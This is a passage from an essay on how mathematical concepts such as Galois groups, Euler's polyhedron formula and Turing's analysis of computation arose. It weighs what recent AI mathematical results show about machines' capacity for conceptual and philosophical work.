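### What Galois's definition did

Évariste Galois's work on equations, from around 1830, shows how useful a definition can be. The quadratic formula solves any equation of degree two using arithmetic and a square root. Mathematicians had found similar but longer formulas for degrees three and four by the sixteenth century. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula covers every equation of degree five. But some equations of degree five, such as x⁵ = 2, can be solved this way, and Abel's proof didn't determine which ones.

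Galois looked at the ways of rearranging an equation's roots. For example, the roots of x⁴ − 5x² + 6 = 0 are √2, −√2, √3 and −√3, and there are 24 ways to rearrange them. Galois kept only the rearrangements that preserve every algebraic relation with rational coefficients among the roots. One such relation is that the square of the first root is 2, so √2 can only stay where it is or change places with −√2. Likewise, √3 can only stay where it is or change places with −√3. That leaves four rearrangements, which form what mathematicians now call the equation's Galois group.

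If you allow √2 to appear in the relations, "the first root equals √2" becomes a relation, so that root can no longer move, and the group shrinks from four rearrangements to two. If you also allow √3, only one rearrangement remains, the one that leaves every root in place. Each time you take a root, the group gets smaller. Galois proved that a formula of the required kind exists exactly when you can shrink the group to a single element through a series of steps that each divide its size by a prime number and meet a further symmetry condition.

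For x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, all 120 rearrangements of the five solutions belong to the group. One permitted step reduces the group to 60 rearrangements, but no permitted step reduces it further, so the solutions cannot be written using only arithmetic and taking roots.

Before Galois, someone who wanted to show this would have had to rule out infinitely many possible formulas. With the definition, they only had to study 120 rearrangements. The proof still takes work, but most of the difficulty was in seeing that the rearrangements were the thing to study.

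Siméon Denis Poisson reviewed Galois's memoir for the Paris Academy in 1831 and reported that the argument was neither clear enough nor developed enough to judge. Galois died the next year, aged 20, and Joseph Liouville published the memoir only in 1846. Galois's idea of a group later became basic to geometry, number theory and physics. If Lean had existed in 1831, mathematicians could have used it to confirm the theorem, but not to find out that groups would matter outside the theory of equations.

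### Taste and understanding

Mathematicians use *research taste* to mean judgement about which problems, definitions and approaches are worth pursuing. It takes taste to pick out a Galois group from the many other things you could define about an equation. Understanding is harder to define than taste.

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of that. He listed many ways to think about a derivative, such as the slope of a tangent, the speed of a moving point, the best straight-line approximation to a curve near a point, and a rule for manipulating symbols. The formal definitions agree, but someone who knows only one of them will miss things that are obvious to a person who can switch between several.

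Thurston also recalled that, early in his career, he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians began to leave the field, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it off. Thurston thought the problem was how he had presented his results, since interesting questions remained. He had written them up in a form that few people could absorb, and had given his colleagues answers when they wanted ways of thinking. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people the background, and that subject grew. OpenAI's release looks a lot like Thurston's work on foliations, but it covers most of mathematics at once.

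Terence Tao is less willing to name one aim. *What Is Good Mathematics?* (2007) lists about twenty qualities that a piece of mathematics can have, including rigour, beauty, usefulness, good exposition and good taste, and warns that a field can suffer if it pursues one at the expense of the rest. Tao's main example is Szemerédi's theorem. In 1936 Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers must contain evenly spaced sequences, such as 3, 7, 11, 15, of every finite length. Endre Szemerédi proved it in 1975. The theorem has few direct uses, but the attempts to prove it and to find new proofs connected several distant fields, and in 2004 Ben Green and Tao used it to show that the primes contain such sequences of every finite length. It took about seventy years for the conjecture's value to become clear.

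Litt explains taste in more ordinary terms. He told Epoch AI that mathematicians develop analogies and private philosophies about their subject. These can seem mystical, he said, but may just be a way of compressing many absorbed ideas into a form a person can use. He also thought that much progress comes from people working through examples until they notice something odd. He most likes exceptional examples, such as those found by searching an infinite collection of objects for the 26 that fit no pattern. He said that automating this kind of search would be "a really big deal", even if the system were worse than the median professional mathematician.

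If Litt is right about compression, there is no obvious reason why a language model couldn't acquire taste, since it has been trained on more mathematics than anyone has read. He also said in that interview that models had not really solved problems that needed creativity, but the autumn's results have made that remark out of date. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) quotes the mathematician Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from a different field. He was surprised to find it in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that had almost nothing in common. The model didn't invent the trick, but knowing where an old trick will work is a large part of what mathematicians call taste.

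### Conjectures and definitions from machines

Computers have proposed conjectures for decades. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It eventually used a simple test of interest, keeping a proposed inequality only if it held for every graph on file and gave a sharper bound than all the earlier conjectures for at least one of them. One conjecture was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. Fan Chung proved it in 1988. So a crude automatic test of interest can yield a conjecture that a good mathematician thinks worth proving, although people still had to pick the good conjectures out of a long list.

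In 2021 researchers at DeepMind and Marc Lackenby and András Juhász of Oxford trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature, which comes from algebra, from measurements of the knot's geometry. The network did well, which showed that the two were connected, and its predictions depended mostly on three of the measurements. Lackenby and Juhász combined those three into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how closely it tracks the signature. They found counterexamples to their first version, then proved a corrected one.

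Programs have made definitions too. HR, which Simon Colton wrote in the 1990s, came up with "refactorable" numbers, which are divisible by the number of divisors they have. For example, 8 has four divisors and is divisible by 4. Two mathematicians had defined these numbers a few years earlier, and the numbers have remained a curiosity.

The definitions of 2026 are far more impressive. Proofs like that of the Unique Games Conjecture need a code, a way of writing a candidate answer so redundantly that a few random checks will expose a bad one. Moshkovitz reports that OpenAI's model invented "a completely new bizarre code" by a recursive construction unlike those specialists had been using. The manuscript on the zeta function also contains a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers in a set pass some test, although Leech and colleagues note that its stated contribution is to make two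 existing methods work together. These are real inventions, but each served a problem that people had already posed. None of them yet resembles Galois's groups, which other people took up for purposes Galois never had.

Researchers have also tried to measure mathematical interest directly. For *A Matter of Interest* (2025), Mishra, Machino and colleagues asked crowd workers, Mathematical Olympiad competitors and language models how interesting they found various problems. Many models broadly agreed with the people on average, but most didn't reproduce the spread of human opinion, and their reasons matched the human ones only weakly. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write and improve small programs that score how interesting a concept is. The best of these led an automatic explorer to more of elementary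 number theory than hand-written rules did. People already find elementary number theory interesting, so this shows that a system can recover human taste in a well-known area, but it's harder to say how useful the scores would be in a new one.

### Would better taste be better evidence?

Defining concepts, choosing problems and explaining results look more like philosophy than proving theorems does. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the calculations are easy, but finding the right concept of rational choice is hard. So if an AI system did this kind of work well in mathematics, that would be stronger evidence of its philosophical competence than another proof would be.

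Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a competent system has a 0.5 chance of introducing a mathematical theory that specialists adopt, and an incompetent one has a 0.1 chance, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. If the probability of competence starts at 0.3, then out of 100 systems, 15 competent and 7 incompetent ones succeed, so a success raises the probability to about 0.68. In the earlier example, where an incompetent system could get famous proofs by search and checking, a success raised it from 0.3 to only 0.33. The theory is stronger evidence of competence than a famous proof, even though a competent system is less likely to produce the theory.

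But the 0.1 may be too low, because theorems eventually test definitions in mathematics. For example, a system could have found the new code in the Unique Games proof by trying a thousand strange codes and keeping the one that made the proof work, with no sense of which codes were natural. Moshkovitz suspects there may also be a proof using a different code, which she does consider natural. Lean would accept either proof, so training a system only to produce proofs that Lean accepts would not favor the more natural one.

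You could extend this to definitions that don't belong to any one proof. Suppose a definition takes 200 lines to set up in Lean and shortens each of 30 existing proofs from 50 lines to 20. It adds 200 lines and removes 900, and a computer can work that out today. A developer could reward a model for reducing the total length in this way, and the model might become very good at definitions without learning anything that helps with Newcomb's problem.

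This reward would be a poor guide to the best definitions, though. In 1831 Galois's groups had been used to prove one main theorem, so they would have scored badly, and nobody can wait seventy years to reward a model. If an AI system reliably came up with definitions that proved useful only much later, in areas it had never seen, that would be good evidence of something more general than a trained habit of shortening proofs. The October results are too recent to provide that evidence, and they started from other people's questions.

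Even very good taste in mathematics might not be enough for success in philosophy, because philosophers agree less about what counts in a definition's favour. Nearly every mathematician thinks better of a definition if it leads to deep theorems and short proofs. But if a definition of rational choice implies that you should take only one box in Newcomb's problem, one philosopher will count that as a success and another as a refutation.

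Weinberg is more hopeful. He points out that some philosophical questions have answers, such as whether an argument is valid or whether a principle is compatible with a particular judgement. He adds that most solutions philosophers offer are conditional, of the form "if you accept this, then you should accept that", and he expects AI to be good at conditional reasoning. He is probably right about that, and success at proving theorems is already decent evidence that AI will do well in this part of philosophy. It is weaker evidence for Newcomb's problem, where philosophers disagree about which premises to accept.

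## Euler's polyhedron formula: proof, counterexample and redefinition

Some mathematical concepts came out of arguments in which one person claimed a theorem and another produced a counterexample. Philosophers do much the same when they test a definition against an awkward case. If the two activities are alike, an AI system that is good at the mathematical one has some of the skill needed for the philosophical one. The best-known mathematical example is Euler's polyhedron formula. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) tells its story as a dialogue in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in the footnotes.

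A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces. Let V, E and F be the numbers of its vertices (corners), edges and faces. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that V − E + F = 2 for the solids he tried, and conjectured that this was true of every polyhedron. A cube, for example, has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pyramid with a square base gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2.

The concept of an edge mattered even at this stage. Euler had to find a new word for it, because earlier geometers had thought about solids mainly in terms of faces and angles. About a century earlier, Descartes had written down two facts that together imply the formula, but he never combined them. Lakatos attributes this to Descartes still thinking in terms of angles.

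### Cauchy's proof

In 1811 Augustin-Louis Cauchy offered a proof, which you can follow on a cube. If you cut one face out of a hollow cube made of thin rubber, you can stretch the rest flat on a table. You have lost a face but no edges or vertices, so vertices minus edges plus faces is now 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.

The next step is to draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and splits one face into two, so the total doesn't change. The cube's five remaining faces need five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.

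We then remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total doesn't change. The last triangle has a total of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the total was also 1 before we removed any. Putting back the face we cut out makes it 2.

Many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought this settled the matter, but Lakatos's pupils find fault with all three steps. For example, if you remove a triangle from the middle of the network, you lose a face and nothing else, so the total drops. The teacher replies that you should only remove triangles from the boundary. A pupil then does so in an order that eventually breaks the network in two, which also changes the total. The proof works only if the triangles are removed in a suitable order, which Cauchy had assumed was trivial to find.

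Lakatos calls these *local* counterexamples. They refute a step in the proof, but the cube still obeys the formula. A *global* counterexample refutes the formula itself.

### Monsters

Simon Lhuilier found a global counterexample in 1812–13, with help from a friend's mineral collection, in which some crystals had another crystal inside them. A cube with a cubic hollow has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Lhuilier also considered a picture frame whose front and back slope, so that each consists of four faces. For this frame, V − E + F = 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Twenty years later Johann Hessel added another counterexample, two tetrahedra that share an edge. A tetrahedron has 4 vertices, 6 edges and 4 faces, and the pair has two vertices and one edge in common, so V − E + F = 6 − 11 + 8 = 3.

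You could give up the conjecture, which Lakatos calls surrender. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) lists five other responses that Lakatos distinguished, three of which matter most here.

*Monster-barring* means denying that a proposed counterexample is a polyhedron. When one pupil produces the hollow cube, another replies that a polyhedron is one surface and the hollow cube is two. When the twin tetrahedra appear, he adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. For the picture frame, he invents a condition on how planes can cut a polyhedron. Ernest de Jonquières actually argued this way in 1890. One pupil suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would make the formula impossible to refute but useless.

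*Exception-barring* means accepting that the awkward objects are polyhedra and restricting the claim, for example to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. But you can't tell whether your list of exceptions is complete. Lhuilier seems to have thought his was, though he had missed the twin tetrahedra. You could instead restrict the claim to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes, but that would needlessly exclude many dented solids that also obey the formula.

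*Lemma-incorporation* means using the counterexample to find the step of the proof that failed, then making that step a condition of the theorem. If you cut a face out of the picture frame, the rest won't stretch flat. The revised theorem therefore claims the formula only for "simple" polyhedra, meaning those that do stretch flat after losing a face. This one condition excludes the frame, the hollow cube and the twin tetrahedra.

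In *Proofs and Refutations (II)* a pupil attacks the new theorem with a small cube centred on top of a larger one. This solid is simple, but it gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The formula fails because the face around the base of the small cube is a ring. Cauchy assumed that every diagonal splits a face in two, but a diagonal from the ring's inner boundary to its outer boundary leaves it in one piece. So the theorem must also require that every diagonal of a face divides it.

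Ring-shaped faces can also hide a counterexample. If the front and back of the picture frame are flat, each is a single ring-shaped face, and the count is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The frame then satisfies the formula only because the two rings raise the count by 2 and the hole lowers it by 2.

### The concept that came out of the proof

A solid is simple, in Lakatos's sense, if you could inflate its surface into a sphere, whatever the number or shape of its faces. The term started as a fix for one step of an argument, but it turned out to describe an important topological property, one that bending and stretching don't change.

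Once mathematicians thought about polyhedra in this way, they could ask what V − E + F equals on other surfaces. For a closed orientable surface (one that is in one piece, has no boundary and has two distinct sides), V − E + F = 2 − 2g, where g is the genus, or number of holes. A cube has no holes, so its total is 2. A picture frame has one hole and a total of 0, and a frame with two openings has a total of −2. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits the proof to Henri Poincaré, who showed in 1895 that surfaces you can deform into one another have the same total.

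Poincaré's work led to *homology*, which uses algebra to count the different kinds of holes in a shape. These counts are called Betti numbers. For the surfaces here, they are the number of separate pieces, the number of independent loops that don't bound any part of the surface, and the number of regions of space that the surface seals off. The picture frame has two such loops, one running around the whole frame and one around a single bar. The number of pieces, minus the number of loops, plus the number of sealed regions equals V − E + F, as long as no face is a ring.

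| Solid | V − E + F | Pieces − loops + sealed regions |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 | 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | 2 − 0 + 2 = 4 |
| Picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | 1 − 0 + 2 = 3 |

So the monsters are now ordinary cases of a better theorem. But monster-barring also had some success. The rule that exactly two faces meet at every edge began as an excuse for ignoring the twin tetrahedra, and it is now part of topologists' definition of a closed surface. Nobody could have told from that one counterexample that the rule would be worth keeping.

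### Repairing a definition of justice

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) traces the philosophical version back to Plato's *Republic*. Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what you owe. Socrates asks about a man who lends you a weapon while sane and demands it back after going mad. You could reply that justice is paying your debts except to madmen, which would be exception-barring. Polemarchus instead says that friends owe one another good and not harm. This is closer to lemma-incorporation, because he is looking for the reason that paying debts seemed just. Philosophers still work this way, as they did after Edmund Gettier's counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

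The likeness to philosophy does not extend to the proof, which covers every simple polyhedron without ring-shaped faces, including those nobody has thought of. Any new apparent counterexample must either violate one of the conditions or expose a mistake in the proof. By contrast, someone who repairs a definition of justice has only checked it against the cases people have come up with so far.

Mathematicians can also leave a dispute over a word unsettled. Lakatos's pupils argue about whether the picture frame is really a polyhedron, and their argument sounds very philosophical. But one theorem covers surfaces like spheres and another covers surfaces with holes, and both hold whatever we call the frame. Philosophers find it harder to leave such disputes unsettled, because people who ask about justice, for example, still want an answer after a philosopher has defined something else.

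Redefinition has a partial counterpart in philosophy. Rudolf Carnap recommended *explication*, replacing a vague concept with a precise one and judging the replacement by how useful it is. Decision theorists have done something like this for Newcomb's problem. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, and under causal decision theory, the act with the best expected effects. Both theories are precise enough to prove theorems about. But you still have to decide how many boxes to take, and the theories give different answers, whereas a geometer with two definitions of "polyhedron" never has to choose between them in this way.

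Philosophers may also disagree about whether a case is a counterexample. Drucker and Mahowald asked five people, three of them philosophy graduate students, to judge 60 counterexamples written by a language model. Pairs of judges agreed on 57 to 78 per cent of them, compared with the roughly half to two-thirds expected by chance. For example, they disagreed about whether a mother who tells her child "You left the milk out again" is accusing the child of something. Many of these counterexamples were poor, so the figures probably understate how often philosophers agree about good ones such as Socrates'. By contrast, anyone who counts the picture frame's vertices, edges and faces will find that V − E + F is 0.

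### How much of mathematics works like this?

The logician Solomon Feferman thought that Lakatos had described only a small part of mathematics. In *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics* (1981), he accepts that the pattern is real and gives a clearer example of it than the polyhedra. In 1821 Cauchy claimed that when an infinite series of continuous functions converges, its sum is also continuous. But Joseph Fourier already had a series of smooth waves that adds up to a graph with sudden jumps. Niels Henrik Abel pointed this out in 1826 and restricted the claim to a safe class of functions. In 1847 Philipp Seidel found a hidden assumption in Cauchy's proof, that the sums approach their limit at a common rate everywhere. Mathematicians now call this uniform convergence.

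Feferman objects that many other concepts arose without any counterexample. Mathematicians gave imaginary numbers a rigorous basis, and added "points at infinity" to geometry, without anyone having refuted a theorem. They developed group theory and linear algebra to organise a mass of existing results. Lakatos's picture also doesn't fit number theory, where nobody has seriously disputed what a whole number is. Feferman also rejects the idea that the guessing never ends. He thinks proofs reach "resting points", after which criticism no longer improves them, although people may still generalise the results.

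The 2009 post *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* makes a narrower objection. It accepts that mathematicians change their central concepts for good reasons, and that the polyhedra obeying Euler's formula were worth singling out, but doubts that proofs and refutations drive such changes.

Feferman's last objection is the most relevant to AI. He says that Lakatos's account of proof would apply equally well to any "more or less convincing argument", so it can't explain what is distinctive about mathematics. That is a fair criticism of a theory of mathematics, but it also means that the people who repaired Euler's formula by revising definitions to deal with counterexamples were doing something philosophers do too. If Feferman's other objections are right, though, a system could prove many theorems without ever having to revise a definition this way, and you could then infer little from its success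 about whether it can.

### Machines that find counterexamples

Computers are often well suited to refuting conjectures because one exception is enough, as with the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime. A program can often also measure how close a failed attempt came. In 2021 the mathematician Adam Wagner used such measurements to train a neural network by reinforcement learning. The network built graphs piece by piece and got a higher reward the closer they came to violating a conjecture. It refuted several published conjectures this way. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes such methods as turning the search for counterexamples from a personal art into a repeatable engineering process.

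Newer systems try to prove and refute conjectures at the same time. *EULER* (Ren, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that worked on 120 recent conjectures, mostly by translating them into other areas of mathematics. The agents proved 10 and refuted 3. Early tests designed to reject bad translations cut the number of wrong conclusions from 9 to 3.

The most famous refutation came in May, when OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a suitably scaled grid does slightly better, and conjectured that no arrangement could beat it by much. More exactly, he thought the number of pairs could never grow as fast as n raised to any fixed power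 above 1.

The model found arrangements in which it does. Erdős's grid is related to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries produce many more pairs at distance one. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that the number of pairs can reach n to the power 1.014 for infinitely many n. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Daniel Litt calls it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he finds exciting in itself.

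Thomas Bloom, one of those mathematicians, asked whether the proof had taught people anything new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes", because it showed that number theory has much more to offer this kind of geometry than anyone had suspected. But nobody had to redefine "point" or "distance". In Lakatos's terms, the right response to this counterexample was surrender. The model's counterexample was very ingenious, but finding a counterexample like this doesn't test whether a system can repair a concept.

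### Has an AI system revised a concept?

AI systems now routinely change their plans when they meet a counterexample. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system in which some agents reason forwards from the assumptions, some work backwards from the goal, and others look for counterexamples to proposed steps. One problem was about the cost of spreading n equal piles of sand evenly over a square. The answer was already known for the surface you get by joining the square's opposite edges, so the agents set out to show that joining the edges made little difference.

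The system represented possible solutions as maps of heights, with a limit on how steep a map could be. It planned to subtract a correction from each map so that its opposite edges matched. Then an agent found a map that was already as steep as allowed exactly where the correction would make it steeper, so the coordinating agent dropped the plan. The system instead took two similar maps and used half the difference between them. This changed the maps but preserved the one average that the proof needed, and Lean later verified the result.

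This is a good example of responding to what Lakatos called a local counterexample. The agents worked out what the proof really required and found new objects that met that requirement. However, the theorem was given in advance and its concepts never changed.

Aggarwal and colleagues gave a system numerical data about polyhedra, some with surfaces like spheres and others with surfaces like picture frames. One agent proposed formulas, while another controlled which surfaces the first agent saw and tried to stop it from finding a provable statement. An automatic prover judged the formulas. The full system connected V − E + F with the Betti numbers. About 5.7 per cent of its statements used the number of loops, compared with 3.2 per cent when the agents got no reward for provability. A formula-fitting program with neither reinforcement learning nor an opponent never used the number of loops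 in 750 statements.

That supports Lakatos's claim that attempts at proof help people find concepts. But the researchers knew the answer and supplied quantities from linear algebra that gave it after one subtraction, whereas Poincaré had to see that such quantities were worth studying. Aggarwal and colleagues themselves say that no AI system has yet independently produced a concept as clear and significant as homology or the group.

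They also gave some of the same data to language models and asked for an interesting formula. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra didn't recognise the topology in any of 60 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did in 12. The test was slightly harsh because the prompts didn't ask where the numbers came from. Given a strong hint about shape, Astra typically produced a formula that was true of every row but still missed the topology, while Fable recognised it every time. Memory may partly explain Fable's results, since models trained after the paper's first version could often describe the paper. Even so, it is surprising that a model as good at mathematics as Astra so rarely recognised a textbook concept.

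Drucker and Mahowald had language models test and revise short definitions of 20 philosophical concepts, such as "A game is an activity done for fun." One model produced a counterexample, in this case a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game, and another repaired the definition. The longest runs lasted 50 rounds. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but their rated accuracy stopped improving after about two rounds. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48 to 9 per cent, so the models were increasingly revising definitions in response to invalid ones.

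The experiment is limited because a language model did most of the judging, and it accepted about twice as many counterexamples as people did. Nobody ran the game with human players, who might also run out of good ideas after two rounds. The models were also older than those that produced 2026's mathematical results, and Claude Opus 4.5 did the best of them. Still, their failures are informative because they mostly added lists of exceptions, like the pupil who excludes cavities, then tunnels, and so on. If newer models could replace such a list with one short condition that also handled cases they hadn't seen, as "simple" did for polyhedra, that would be much better evidence of philosophical competence than another refuted conjecture.

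## Turing's analysis of computation: a philosophical question that became mathematics

In the 1930s Alan Turing made the concept of calculating by rule precise enough to prove theorems about. This concept came from outside mathematics, unlike that of a polyhedron, which mathematicians revised to save a theorem they already had. Turing's work is probably the clearest case of a philosophical question becoming a mathematical one, so it helps to see which parts of the change a system good at proofs could have made.

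The question arose from a problem in first-order logic, the standard formal language for claims about "all" or "some" things. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method that would determine whether any given formula of this logic is provable. They called this the main problem of mathematical logic and expected a solution. The simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not" already had such a method, the truth table. To test "P or not P", you work out its value when P is true and when P is false. It passes because it is true in both cases. A formula with 20 different letters needs about a million rows, but they can all be filled in mechanically.

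To prove that no method exists for first-order logic, you have to say what would count as a method. Nobody would have needed a definition if someone had found a method, because people could have examined it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes the informal idea as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, in finitely many steps and without insight or ingenuity. That description is clear enough for most purposes, but "ingenuity" is too vague a term to prove much about.

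### A person with pencil and paper

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, began by asking what a person can actually do while computing a number. (The word "computer" then meant someone who calculated for a living.)

The person writes symbols on paper ruled into squares, like those in a child's arithmetic book. Turing thought a single long row of squares would do, since the second dimension is only a convenience. He assumed a finite stock of symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would differ too slightly for anyone to tell apart. He also assumed the person can take in only a limited number of squares at once. For example, you can't tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. You have to compare them digit by digit, which takes several steps.

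In one step, the person can shift attention only a limited distance along the paper and change at most one symbol, since they can make bigger changes over several steps. The person's next step depends only on the symbols in view and on the person's "state of mind", such as remembering to carry a one. Turing assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter, again because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart.

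"State of mind" is the vaguest term in this argument, so Turing added a version without it. Suppose the person does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets everything. To continue later, the person has to leave a note explaining how to do the next step and how to write the next note. The note replaces the state of mind, and it consists of more symbols on paper.

These limits lead to the Turing machine, which has a tape divided into squares, a finite number of internal states, and a table of rules. For each state and each symbol the machine might read, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. For example, a machine with a single working state can add one to a binary number. It starts at the right-hand digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves one square left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes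 the last two digits to 0 and the next one to 1, leaving 1100 (twelve).

To imitate a person, you give the machine one state for each of the person's states of mind. With 50 states of mind, 10 possible symbols and 3 squares in view at a time, there are 50 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 50,000 possible situations, so a table with 50,000 rows covers everything the person might do. It doesn't matter how rich the states of mind are, because the table only has to list what the person does in each. A machine that reads one square at a time can do the same work in more steps, using extra states to track what it has just read.

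### A question no machine can answer

A machine's table is a finite string of symbols, so you can write it on another machine's tape. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which can carry out the table of any other machine. One program can also take another program as its input, which leads to the *halting problem* of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input.

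It can be hard to tell whether a program will ever halt. A program that searches for positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ = c³, and halts if it finds them, will run forever, but proving this means proving a case of Fermat's Last Theorem. A general method for solving the halting problem would therefore settle many mathematical questions.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. Suppose a program H could. You could then write a program Q that takes any program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H's answer is yes, Q loops forever. If it is no, Q halts. Now suppose Q runs on its own text. If Q halts, then H's answer was yes, so Q loops forever. If Q doesn't halt, then H's answer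 was no, so Q halts. Both cases are contradictory, so H can't exist.

People usually credit the halting argument to Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" doesn't occur in his paper. His machines were supposed to print digits forever, and he asked whether a program could identify the ones that do, which he called "circle-free". If it could, you could build a machine that tests every machine in turn and prints the first digit of the first one that passes, the second digit of the second, and so on. Eventually it tests its own description. If it passes, it has to compute its next digit by first computing that same digit, so it gets stuck and should have failed. If it fails, it moves on and keeps printing digits forever, so it should have passed. Turing knew a shorter proof but thought it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". Stephen Kleene published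 the halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in a 1958 book.

Turing next showed that no machine can determine whether any given machine will ever print a 0. For each machine, he wrote a formula of first-order logic that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints a 0. A machine that could decide which formulas are provable could therefore decide which machines ever print a 0, so no such machine exists.

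### Between a theorem and a definition

Hilbert and Ackermann, though, had asked for a method that a person could follow. To conclude that no such method exists, you need the *Church–Turing thesis*, the claim that a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person can do by rule. The thesis is also named after Alonzo Church, who reached the same conclusion about the problem a few months before Turing, using a different definition.

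A person can compute anything a Turing machine can, by following the machine's table. Turing's thesis is the converse, that a Turing machine can compute anything a person can compute by rule. The thesis isn't an ordinary theorem, because "what a person can do by rule" isn't a mathematical term. You could define Turing machines in Lean and check the proof that none of them solves the halting problem. You could also formalize Turing's limits on a person calculating, and check that a machine can imitate anyone who stays within them. But Lean couldn't check that every possible way of calculating by rule stays within those limits.

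Turing himself wrote that all arguments for the thesis must be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", and so rather unsatisfactory mathematically. In 1954 he wrote that a closely related claim had a status "something between a theorem and a definition", and that propaganda suited it better than proof.

Kleene argued more simply that the thesis can't be proved because it involves a vague concept. The logician Elliott Mendelson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gave a good reply. The easy converse, that a person following a fixed method can calculate whatever a Turing machine can compute, involves the same vague concept, yet Mendelson considered its proof as clear as any in mathematics. The thesis is harder to prove because it covers every method anyone could ever think of.

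The thesis is also narrower than many people assume. It is about what people can calculate, and it doesn't rule out a physical device that could do more. A machine that took one second over its first step, then halved the time for each step after that, would finish infinitely many steps within two seconds and could then report whether a program had halted. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and Turing's analysis doesn't address whether physics allows anything similar.

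### What persuaded people

Church had proposed that the functions people can calculate by rule are the ones definable in his lambda calculus, a system based on repeated substitution. He wrote in a November 1935 letter that Kurt Gödel regarded this proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel accepted it only after seeing Turing's analysis, which he later described as correct beyond any doubt. Church granted that Turing's definition had the advantage of being obviously right.

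Turing proved in an appendix that his definition and Church's pick out the same functions, so Gödel can't have preferred Turing's because it gave better results. Church had described a large class of functions, and nobody could think of a calculable function outside it. Turing gave a reason why no such function could exist, based on what a person does when calculating.

Suppose a developer rewarded an AI model for proposing definitions of computability that provably agree with everyone else's. Church and Turing would have earned the same reward, although only Turing persuaded Gödel. A proof checker can confirm that their definitions are equivalent, but not that Turing gave a much better argument for his.

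Many people found the agreement between definitions itself persuasive. Besides Turing's machines and Church's calculus, logicians tried recursion equations, rules for rewriting strings and idealised computers with numbered registers, and every attempt gave the same class of functions. This is good evidence that the class is natural. But the logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error, since people with the same blind spot would also agree.

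In the 1920s some people thought that the calculable functions were the primitive recursive ones, roughly those you can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. In 1928 Ackermann described a calculable function that isn't primitive recursive. In a simple version, each value uses the next operation in a series that starts with addition, multiplication and powers, where each operation repeats the one before. The first value is 1 + 1 = 2, the second is 2 × 2 = 4 and the third is 3³ = 27. The fourth is a tower of four 4s, a number with about 8 × 10¹⁵³ digits. You could work out any value by rule, given enough time and paper, but the function eventually outgrows every primitive recursive one.

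Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, also think the agreement is weak evidence, and they consider Turing's analysis by far the strongest argument. But they see weaknesses in its details, such as the assumption that a string of symbols can represent every elaborate data structure. They propose four postulates instead:

- A calculation is a sequence of states.
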